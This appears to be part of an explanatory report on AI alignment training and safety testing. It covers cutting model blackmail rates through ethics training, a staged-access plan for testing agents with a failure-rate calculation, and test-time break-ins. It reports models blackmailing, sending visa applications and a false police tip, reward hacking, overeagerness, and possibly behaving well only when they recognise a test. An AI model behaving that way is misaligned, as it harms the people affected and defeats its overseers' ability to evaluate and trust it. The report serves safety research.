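| Similar cases, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those cases with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

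Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of cases like the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the material, even though the advice concerned a person's dilemma and not the model's own. The difference was bigger in separate automated audits, where training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories in which AIs behave well.

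They conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better than others is more effective than only showing it good behaviour. The quality of the explanation clearly matters, because misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent without the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles. But the reasons may not account for all of the improvement. The better sets of cases similar to the tests also contained ethical reasoning, so the advice may have generalised further partly because it was so unlike the tests.

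Training on a test also makes that test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on cases like these. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Haiku 4.5 reportedly sent the visa applications and the false police tip. Those failures have little in common with blackmail, so they don't prove anything about this training, but they show that a good score on the blackmail test can miss a lot of other misbehavior.

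More encouragingly, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only a stand-in for real use, and that nobody checked whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

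*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, is more pessimistic. It warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers will find it harder to tell whether a model has absorbed a principle or just recognised a test.

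Tests can also concentrate on the wrong failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, classifies 43.4 per cent of 3,607 complaints about AI agents as overeagerness and only 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints. Users may also not notice when an agent cheats successfully, so the true share of reward hacking is probably higher. Still, a developer who tested only for reward hacking would learn little about overeagerness, the problem users report most often.

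### When the test causes the incident

Provoking a failure can also harm people outside the test, as OpenAI's cybersecurity tests did at Hugging Face. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Anthropic's own break-ins partly to a failure of operational security, and also to motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, but it still ran models that had them without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

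One response is to test only in sealed environments, which would have prevented these incidents but makes tests less realistic. A developer could instead increase an agent's access in stages, as biologists did after Asilomar:

1. The agent works in a sandbox with no outside connection.
2. It works with copies of real websites and services.
3. It uses a few live sites whose owners have agreed to the test.
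4. It does ordinary work under close monitoring.

The developer would decide before each stage what would end it, for example any attempt to reach a system outside the task. Writing the rule down first matters because people find it easy to explain away a failure once they have seen it, as NASA did with its damaged seals. Suppose that an agent breaks a limit in 1 run out of 200, and that a stage consists of 600 runs. If every violation ends the stage, the agent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing:

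(1 − 1/200)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If staff explain away half of the violations, the chance rises to about 22 per cent:

(1 − 1/400)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

A strict rule will sometimes stop a test for a harmless reason, delaying a company that is racing to release a model. Defining violations carefully could reduce these unnecessary stops, since Hoang's chess games suggest that clearer instructions can remove some of them. The company should not change the definition during a stage, because the people who want to continue would then be deciding what counts as a reason to stop.

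Staged access also helps with hazards that nobody has imagined, because agents that still have little access may find a route that no analyst drew. The analyst can add that route to the STPA diagram and write a constraint for it before the next stage. Staged access would not help with an agent that behaved well until it had enough access to do irreversible harm.
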